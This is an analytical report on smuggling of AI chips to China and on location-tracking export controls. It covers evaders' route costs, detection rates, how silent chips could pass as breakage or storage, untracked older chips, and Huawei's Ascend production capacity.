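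Suppose, again with invented figures, that a buyer needs the equivalent of 10,000 reference chips while attested pings are in force. One route can supply 3,000 at $40,000 each and another can supply 5,000 at $48,000, which leaves 2,000 to find. At that volume a transplant would cost $61,000 per chip, less than the $70,000 for plain smuggling. If the second route could supply 6,500, the buyer would need only 500 more. The transplant's fixed cost would then be spread over fewer chips, raising its price to $91,000 each, and the buyer would choose plain smuggling instead. Whether the fixed cost is worth paying therefore depends on how many chips the buyer still needs after using the cheaper routes. A regulator who closes one of those routes can make substitution worthwhile for a buyer who previously had no use for it.

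Volume also changes the probability of detection. CNAS calculated in 2023 that if 10,000 of 1 million exported chips were missing, 229 random inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. With the same number of inspections, the chance falls to about 20% for 1,000 missing chips and about 2% for 100. One discovery can lead investigators to the rest of the operation. If inspectors pick chips at random and can tell when one is missing, a large evader therefore faces a higher *p* than a small one and has more to gain from a convincing stand-in.

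### Deterrence and displacement

The formula applies a standard idea from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. That utility depends on the gain, the probability of conviction, the punishment and the person's attitude to risk. The route-cost formula leaves out attitudes to risk. An evader who dislikes risk would consider a 50% chance of losing $60,000 worse than a certain loss of $30,000.

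Becker cites studies of seven kinds of serious crime in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a stronger effect on crime than the severity of punishment. If chip smugglers behave the same way, better detection would deter them more than a proportionate increase in penalties. Becker's approach also implies that offenders compare one offence with another, so a crackdown on one can push them toward a different one, a shift criminologists call displacement.

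Good evidence suggests that drug traffickers change routes in response to enforcement. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, modelled traffickers as taking the cheapest path along Mexico's roads to the US border. Mayors from the National Action Party (PAN) tended to support the federal crackdown on trafficking, so the model treated a municipality as closed to traffickers after a PAN candidate narrowly won. Close elections are partly decided by chance, which helps to separate the effect of the crackdown from other local trends. When the model predicted that a route would shift into another municipality, the value of drugs seized there rose by about 18%.

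Offenders can also change their methods. A study summarised in CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* found that after the port of Rotterdam tightened security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, bypassing checks or supplying information and access cards. Someone evading chip tracking could similarly bribe an employee of a seller or auditor instead of building a better decoy.

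But displacement is far from universal. Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the measure's target, in 27%. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of interventions over larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

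Cars offer a closer parallel to a regime that tracks only new chips. The European Union required electronic immobilisers in all new cars from 1998, while older cars without them stayed on the road. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) estimate that immobilisers halved the probability of car theft in the Netherlands on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. Partial coverage can therefore prevent a good deal of crime.

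Chip smuggling is probably more like drug trafficking than car theft. Dell expects more displacement where offenders can change location without hurting their aims much, and a Chinese AI company cares little whether its chips came through Malaysia or Thailand. Many car thieves can give up, and so can a small chip broker, but a company that needs thousands of chips to train its models has a stronger reason to look for another route.

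### Whether smugglers optimise

The main objection is that smugglers may not compare costs so carefully. *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction* (Caulkins and MacCoun, 2003) examines the American drug trade, where retail prices for cocaine and heroin fell by 70–80% while the number of people imprisoned for drug offences rose from 42,000 in 1980 to 470,000 in 2000. If dealers demanded compensation for the risk of prison, tougher enforcement should have raised prices. Caulkins and MacCoun accept that dealers respond to incentives, but argue that this does not show they maximise their expected returns.

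Later work has not resolved the puzzle. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, still consider the theory sensible on average in the long run, but describe many ways prices can depart from it for years. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices, though the few studies available all had serious problems. A chip smuggler might likewise underestimate the risk of detection, or keep using a familiar method after it stops being the cheapest.

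Drug couriers, however, do seem to be paid more when they risk longer sentences. Bjerk and Mason (2014), in *The Market for Mules*, collected court statements about couriers caught at California's crossings with Mexico between 2006 and 2010. Those carrying cocaine or methamphetamine were paid about $1,200 more for each extra year in prison they could expect if caught. Bjerk and Mason put the chance of being caught at very roughly 5–10%, which implies that couriers priced a year in prison at $12,000 to $24,000. The pay figures come from people who had just been arrested and may not have told the truth, but the pattern is hard to explain if couriers ignored the risk.

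Comparing routes also demands less of smugglers than the theory of drug prices does. Becker does not assume perfect knowledge, and a broker with 100 chips needs no precise estimate to see that $251,000 is more than $70,000. Mistakes matter when two routes cost nearly the same, so the formula is a poor guide to exactly when an evader will switch. It also does not predict how many would-be smugglers will give up. CSET's Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost of evading location checks could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

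## Plain smuggling and what tracking adds to its cost

Nearly all known diversion of AI chips is plain smuggling, so other routes would have to cost less than smuggling to replace it. Tracking would make smuggling more expensive only if the regulator acted on what the checks found. With ping-based checks, the findings would mostly be chips that don't respond.

### How many chips reach China

The estimate Tavenner cites, of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, probably comes from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 466,000 chips for the same period, with a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk has published a figure of 452,000, but it counts H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's median in that unit is higher, at about 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million),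 because many of the smuggled chips are faster than an H100. That median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. For diversion, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, then adjusted the total down for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and up for undetected schemes. For resale, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use a broker. Because every input is uncertain, Epoch AI repeated the calculations many times with values drawn at random from each range. The median was 530,000 H100-equivalents for diversion and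 700,000 for resale.

The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption of 25%, within a range of 10% to 80%, is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 1 million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%.

Detected cases therefore set only a minimum, and only if the allegations are true and the chips arrived. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. The Megaspeed case is uncertain. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips the company had imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all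 of them after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If every chip is accounted for, Epoch AI's list would shrink by well over a third.

Newer reporting could instead raise the total. According to Grunewald, two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than Epoch AI's entire April list, although some of the chips may already be on it. Because one news report could more than double the total, it is a poor guide to how much smuggling remains hidden.

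CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range that Epoch AI reports as 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure, so the three estimates are not independent and offer only limited support for one another.

Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At about $31,000 per chip, Epoch AI's figure for the Super Micro orders, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to roughly 100,000 chips through one country. A sixfold difference is hard to explain by the innocent reasons that countries' trade records often disagree, such as different rules for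 goods in transit.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That understates what smuggling contributes to China, though it may be fair for Nvidia's worldwide business, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for numbers on 3 December 2026, and McGuire reports that he could not or would not give them.

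### The routes in trade records and indictments

The smallest transactions appear in public records. C4ADS, a Washington research group, searched Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It reports in *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials sold the chips as part of much larger equipment contracts. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or about the price of one server. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents name.

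Prosecutors describe larger shipments made through front companies. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) concerns Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property transaction. Four people allegedly used it to buy GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say that 400 A100s arrived between October 2024 and January 2025, and that more than $3.89 million came from China to pay for the scheme. Investigators stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries didn't require a licence at the time, so the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States. Since November 2026, both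 have been among five countries for which most buyers need one.

Some orders fail before any chips ship, so there is nothing to track. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors describe an October 2023 order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a Thai company. During a compliance review, one defendant asked the seller to copy in two associates. The seller noticed that one of them ran a China-based company and that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the email. The chip designer then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. The sale fell through, as did a second attempt to buy 500 servers. These checks worked and cost the seller and designer very little.

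Taiwanese prosecutors allege a scheme that got past more careful checks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary sold B300 systems only to buyers on an approved list who promised not to re-export them. Orders of eight or more servers triggered an on-site inspection. A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech obtained approved status, declared itself the end user and ordered 130 servers through a listed distributor, saying it would install them in Taiwan. EconoTimes reports that the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleges that 74 of the 130 servers reached China. At eight GPUs each, that would be 592 chips.

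Once the chips are in China, the risk falls. Epoch AI notes that Chinese law does not forbid selling them, so resellers can trade fairly openly. Grunewald describes financing documents in which Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

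### What buyers pay

Black-market prices for Nvidia's B300 servers rose about fivefold in a year:

| Date | Server | Price in China |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) |
| June 2026 | B300 | More than 8 million yuan (over $1.1 million) |
| June 2026 | A100 | Up to $82,000, triple the earlier price |
| December 2026 | B300 | $3 million |

The two earlier B300 prices come from Chinese traders who spoke to the Financial Times, as reported in TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). The A100 price is from James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The latest figure is from 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, and was first reported by the South China Morning Post. It is an asking price in a market with almost no stock. Shenzhen resellers say B300 servers are out of stock and buyers have to settle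 for H200s, H100s or A100s.

方 gives the US rental price of a B300 as $7.19 an hour, so renting eight of them around the clock for a year would cost about $504,000. The $3 million black-market price of a server would cover almost six years of that rental, so no one with a legal alternative would pay it.

The black-market price is a Chinese AI company's cost of using the smuggling route, but it is the smuggler's revenue. The difference between that price and the legal one covers freight, bribes and the risk of being caught, and in a shortage it also includes a large profit. Enforcement and new rules have cut supply, so those who still have servers can charge more. The rise from $570,000 to $3 million therefore does not mean that smuggling a server has become five times as costly.

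That profit makes smugglers hard to deter. They sold B300 servers for $570,000 a year ago, so they presumably paid no more than that. Suppose a server still costs a smuggler $600,000 and sells for $3 million. Ignoring other costs, the smuggler breaks even if one server in five gets through. At the June price, just over half would have had to get through. Even if the purchase price has since risen to $1 million, one delivery in three would be enough to break even.

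The November restrictions may also have made it easier to find servers to smuggle. After the United States limited Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, sellers began offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, three people told CNBC (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). The owners of these chips have lost their intended customers, while buyers in China are offering record prices.

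### Real values for the route-cost formula

Prices from individual deals allow a rough check on the formula's terms. Epoch AI lists one broker whose chips cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million, and another whose chips cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. The markups were about $26,500 and $10,400 per H100.

| Term | Evidence | Value per chip |
|---|---|---|
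| Price | Super Micro orders, by Epoch AI's count | About $31,000 |
| Handling and concealment | Markups in two brokers' H100 deals | At most $10,000 to $27,000, as the markup also includes profit and risk |
| Probability of detection | Epoch AI's assumption | 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% |
| Loss if detected | Forfeiture, lost supply and prison | At least a replacement chip if the authorities seize it |

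In the previous section's invented example, smuggling and expected losses came to $13,000 per chip without checks, which is within the range of these markups. But at December's asking price of $375,000, the markup on a B300 is about $300,000.

Epoch AI's 25% detection rate is the share of smuggled computing power that eventually comes to light. The probability that the authorities seize a given chip in transit must be lower, because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The Janford case, in which the authorities allegedly stopped two of four exports, is not typical, because it became a case only after investigators had found the conspirators.

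Prison is the one loss that smugglers cannot recover from later shipments. Each violation of US export law carries up to 20 years, and the Janford defendants also face up to 10 years per smuggling count and 20 per money-laundering count. Judges seldom impose the maximum. If a smuggler were certain to serve 20 years and valued each year at $24,000, the upper figure that Bjerk and Mason derived for drug couriers, the sentence would equal a loss of $480,000, a fifth of the present markup on one B300 server. A company founder who earned $1 million a year would lose $20 million in earnings over the same sentence, about the markup on eight or nine servers.

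Enforcement budgets are small compared with the money in smuggling. At the December price, the 74 servers in the Keelung indictment would sell for $222 million, about half of BIS's requested budget for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald also describe the agency's technology as outdated.

### What a ping adds

Ping-based verification would let regulators notice a missing chip without sending anyone to look for it. But a boxed chip can't respond to a ping, and on most of the routes in the indictments, smugglers divert the chips while they are still in transit or storage. Chips diverted on the way to their declared site never send a first reply.

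A chip registered in Singapore might normally respond to a local landmark within a few milliseconds. If the chip is diverted to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, and someone there switches it on and lets it respond, the round trip through optical fibre will take at least 38 ms. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is in China, but it gives the regulator a good reason to investigate.

A competent smuggler would avoid this by never letting the chip reply. Companies can train and run AI models on a private network, so a chip does not need to reach a landmark to do useful work. Unless the regime or the chip's design makes a reply necessary for the chip to function, the new owner loses almost nothing by blocking replies.

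How much attested pings add to the cost of smuggling depends on how many silent chips the regulator investigates. In the earlier worked example, pings with follow-up raised the detection rate from 5% to 50% and the cost of plain smuggling from $43,000 to $70,000 per chip. Without follow-up, both return to their original levels, apart from the few smugglers who let a chip answer by mistake. If the regulator investigates half of the silent chips, the detection rate is 27.5% and the cost is $56,500. On these figures, every additional 10% of silent chips investigated adds $2,700 to the cost of smuggling a chip.

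### CSET's cost comparison

CSET's researchers tested whether pings or physical inspections are the better use of money. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that there was no scenario in which inspections found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET says pings also scale better as the number of chips grows.

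A 2023 CNAS example, in which 10,000 of 1 million exported chips are missing, shows the advantage of pings over random inspection. An inspector who checked 229 chips at random would find two or three of the missing ones on average. A working ping system would list all 10,000 among the chips that had not replied, and checking each additional chip would cost very little.

But chips also go silent for innocent reasons, so a chip's place on that list is only a lead. How well pings perform depends on whether a silent chip counts as a detection. If it didn't, and every smuggler kept diverted chips offline, pings would detect none of them, and inspections would outperform pings whenever they found even one. Inspections never outperformed pings, so CSET must have assumed either that the regulator gets some value from silence or that some diverted chips answer. Both assumptions are reasonable, but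 the first requires a regulator with the staff and authority to pursue the leads.

Running many scenarios shows that the result holds across the range of assumptions the researchers chose, but it can't correct an assumption that is wrong in all of them. Feldgoise himself says that pings have serious limitations. CSET wants to use the two methods together, and comparing their detections per dollar doesn't directly measure how well that would work.

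### How much silence can pass as breakage

An owner whose chips have gone silent can say that they broke. How far that excuse stretches depends on how much the regulator allows for chance, on top of the 0.45% a year that the supercomputing centre mentioned earlier had to replace. Suppose that a regulator investigates only when the number of silent chips is more than three standard deviations above the expected number, a threshold that honest owners would rarely cross by chance. If chips fail independently, an owner could hide this many diverted chips a year:

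| Chips in the fleet | Expected failures | Diverted chips that could pass as breakage | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 45 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 64 | 0.06% |

A smuggler can hide a smaller share of the chips in a large fleet because its failure rate varies less by chance. Using many small front companies would therefore hide more chips. A hundred companies with 1,000 chips each could together hide about 640 chips a year, ten times as many as a single company with 100,000. The regulator could counter this by adding up the failures that all of a reseller's customers report.

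The failure rate is uncertain. At 0.45%, the supercomputing centre would have replaced about five of its 1,056 GPUs a year. If that figure came from one year's count, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.15% to 1.1%, though several years of data would narrow the range. Heat, heavy use or a bad batch could also raise the rate at another site. A cautious regulator might therefore accept 110 silent chips in a fleet of 10,000 before investigating, and an owner with 45 real failures could then divert 65 chips without triggering an investigation.

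Even then, breakage could hide only a small part of today's smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips into China in 2025. At a loss rate of 65 per 10,000, the declared owners would need about 43 million GPUs to account for that many. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of roughly 22 million H100s at the end of that year.

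### Chips that are said to be in storage

Storage is a much more plausible excuse than breakage when many chips go silent. Nvidia at first could not find 50,000 chips, which were 37% of Megaspeed's imports and about 80 times the number that should break in a year. It eventually said they were in other warehouses. A ping system would have shown them as silent whether they were in a warehouse in Malaysia or running in Shanghai, so someone would still have had to go and open the boxes.

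The regulator could make this excuse expensive to maintain. An owner loses about $63,000 a year in rent on each idle B300, at the US price, so an honest owner has little reason to leave thousands of them in boxes for long. If the regulator set a deadline for the first reply, such as the 90 days suggested earlier, owners with chips in storage would have to report where the chips were and accept a visit. CNAS recommends that BIS require notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. The regulator would then know when the 90 days began and whom to ask.

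The penalty also has to fall on companies that will still be in business, which means resellers and server builders rather than one-off front companies. If too many of the chips a reseller sold failed to respond without explanation, the regulator could hold up the reseller's next shipments until it accounted for those chips. The reseller would then have reason to examine a new buyer as carefully as the seller did in the Thai case. Smugglers who still wanted that reseller's chips would need something at the declared site that could respond.

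## Older untracked chips and non-US accelerators

A smuggler needs a stand-in only for a chip that a regulator might ask about, so a Chinese company that can get enough computing power from chips outside the tracking regime doesn't need decoys or copied keys.

Coverage, the tracked share of relevant computing power, depends heavily on which total the regulator counts as relevant. Even if each of the roughly 100,000 GPUs running Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence matched four H100s, they would make up less than 2% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. But that total includes chips that nobody is likely to divert, such as those in Google's American data centres. For export control, a better total is the computing power that Chinese companies own or could acquire. Coverage by that measure is harder to calculate but probably also very low, because people who smuggled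 chips into China have no reason to enrol them.

Nvidia's software can't monitor other companies' chips either. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the total shipped in the quarter before.

### Chips sold before tracking began

Untracked older chips are chips that were bought before tracking began and have not been enrolled since. Some are already in China, where a tracking law passed now would not reach them. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a third of them smuggled. Chinese law allows their resale, so a company can buy them there without moving them across a border or deceiving anyone.

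Other older chips are in countries such as Malaysia, in data centres that bought them legally. US export law still applies to them, so a smuggler needs the usual false papers and transit countries. But these chips don't have to respond to a tracking server, so the smuggler doesn't need to leave anything in their place. At most, an inspector with old sales records might count them, and then a non-working replica could be useful.

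More of these chips will come up for sale as their owners upgrade. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, wrote in February that US data centres were already retiring H200s. A retired chip usually still works, so it may end up on the second-hand market, where smugglers can buy it.

Older chips are gaining value in China. A100 servers had already tripled in price by June. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, gives an asking price of more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, but it is not a confirmed sale price, and it also covers processors, networking and the links between the GPUs. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a procurement result from 21 October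 in which a university paid less, 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each for two H200 cards. Even at the university's price, a smuggler who paid $31,000 for an H200 abroad, roughly the price per chip in the Super Micro orders, would double their money before other costs.

### Enrolling older chips through firmware

A regulator could bring some older chips into the regime later by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of ping-based verification already works on the H100, though Nvidia's own version will reportedly start with Blackwell. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, so an update for one should work on the other. It is less clear that an update would work on the A100, because Nvidia introduced confidential computing, a security feature that relies on attestation, only with the H100.

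The update has to give the chip a protected secret key, a narrow interface for answering challenges, and software for communicating with the landmarks. If the chip left the factory with a suitable key, the update can use it. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to deliver one to a machine the owner controls, which weakens the identity binding. The cost is modest, which Avellar and Grunewald estimate at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers.

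Getting owners to install it is harder. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that it could give owners a cheap way to prove they still have their chips, and give sellers more permitted customers. They also argue that reliable checks could make governments less likely to extend export controls to more countries. BIS could use its existing controls to require buyers to enrol the chips they already own as a condition of a licence for new ones. This would give a growing cloud company in Malaysia a strong incentive to enrol, but would give none to a company that is closing down and selling its servers.

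Voluntary enrolment would mostly reach honest owners, and the chips most likely to be smuggled would stay unenrolled. A refusal gives the regulator some reason for suspicion, but owners may also refuse because they worry about security or downtime. Enrolment also creates a reason for substitution, because once an older chip has to respond to checks, a smuggler who takes it may want to leave a substitute that responds in its place.

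### How quickly the untracked stock loses importance

Untracked chips matter less as new ones outnumber them. Suppose that every new chip is tracked from a certain day and that total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year. If a fraction *s* of the old chips survives each year, their share of the total after *t* years is

*u* = (*s* / *g*)^*t*.

If total computing power doubles every year and no chips fail, the old chips' share of it falls from 100% to 12.5% in three years.

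Actual growth is faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Growth may have slowed a little since then, because quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

| Annual growth in total computing power | Untracked share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
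|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Tripling | 33% | 11% | 3.7% |

Hardware failures barely change these figures. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, 98.7% of the old chips would still be working after three years, and the 6.4% figure would fall to 6.3%. Older chips may fail more often, but the rate would have to be many times higher to matter much.

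A bigger weakness is the assumption that every new chip is tracked. If only a fraction *e* of new computing power enters the regime, the untracked share after *t* years is

1 − *e* × (1 − 1/*g*^*t*).

If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and four-fifths of new computing power is enrolled in tracking, a quarter of the total would still be untracked after three years. About three-quarters of that untracked power would come from new chips. A regulator who wants high coverage should therefore worry more about gaps in the enrolment of new chips than about the old stock.

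Delay makes the problem of untracked chips worse. If the Chip Security Act became law this month and its requirement took effect a year later, the untracked stock would by then be about 2.5 times as large as it is today.

Untracked chips can remain numerous even as their share of the world's stock falls. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will reach about 55 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Smugglers who obtained 1% of that would have 550,000, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. Most of the stock belongs to large companies that would never sell to a smuggler, but the remainder could supply plain smuggling for several years. The falling share still matters because a Chinese company competing with American ones needs more computing power each year, so a fixed number of old chips meets a shrinking part of its needs.

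Ageing helps smugglers in one way, because an old GPU that has lost value outside China is a cheaper working decoy for a newer one.

### How much Huawei can make

Chinese-made accelerators are outside the tracking regime. The leading ones are Huawei's Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million much faster chips. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. But 880,000 H100-equivalents is more than the median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China over the previous two years.

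The newest Ascend, the 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh as much as a B300. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027. The 950 comes in two versions: the 950PR, which processes users' requests before the model starts to answer, and the 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, which has faster memory for training models and generating answers.

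Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of them, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and the SuperPoD planned for this quarter connects up to 8,192. On paper, a full SuperPoD matches about 4,100 H100s in computing power, while a rack of 72 B300s matches about 240. But distant chips in a SuperPoD share connections, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well this works.

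Output depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The United States tightened its controls on HBM exports to China in December 2024, by which time Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down by source of memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
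| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only the 240,000 chips in the third row rely on Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, has begun small-scale production of a more advanced type and plans a large expansion in 2027.

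Making the processors is a less immediate limit than memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Ascend production needed at most 20,000. But an Ascend takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished chip, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that supplies Nvidia. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer. Huawei could therefore take most of a year to respond to a sudden rise in demand, even with enough memory.

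### Optimistic and sceptical forecasts

Huawei has so far exceeded its own plans. In 2025, Bloomberg reported a target of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, or pieces of silicon, so Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need about 3 million. This comparison somewhat overstates Huawei's progress, because the 950's dies are smaller and half of the chips have slow memory. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the training version of the next chip, the 960, will arrive three quarters early, although Huawei admits that supply can't keep up with demand.

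The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports an even more optimistic forecast by analysts. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, because Chinese firms can supply 90% of a market that mostly excludes Nvidia and still leave buyers with far less computing power than they want.

Epoch AI is much more sceptical about how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply would raise this to about 11 million, but would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

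These comparisons use Nvidia's worldwide output, which is the right standard for the race between American and Chinese AI. But the demand for smuggling depends on how much computing power Chinese companies can get relative to how much they want, and by that measure an extra million H100-equivalents a year is significant.

### Whether supply or price is the constraint

Huawei has been raising its prices. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Even so, its chips are cheap by the standards of the Chinese market. Dividing each price by the chip's computing power on paper allows a rough comparison with smuggled Nvidia chips:

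| Chip | Price in China per chip | Computing power in H100s | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | $16,400 (September) | 0.8 | $20,500 |
| Ascend 950PR | $11,900 (September) | 0.5 | $24,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | $37,300 (September) | 0.5 | $75,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | $112,000 (October) | 1 | $112,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $375,000 (December) | 3.4 | $110,000 |

The Nvidia prices come from server quotes and include other parts, and the B300's 3.4 figure relies on very low-precision arithmetic, which suits inference better than training. But these details can't explain a fivefold difference. If price were the main constraint, buyers would choose an Ascend 910C over an H200. They buy H200s either because they can't get enough Ascends or because an Ascend does less useful work than its specifications suggest.

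There is good evidence of a shortage. TrendForce cites a report that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2026. Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chipmaker, doubled its deliveries to ByteDance, TikTok's developer, to 100,000 this year, partly by giving up GPUs it had meant to use itself. Cambricon, Huawei's largest Chinese rival, has raised prices. Its next chip, the 690, went into volume production in early 2026, according to the brokerage Guohai Securities. The 690 uses even more memory than the 950DT, so Cambricon is competing with Huawei for scarce memory.

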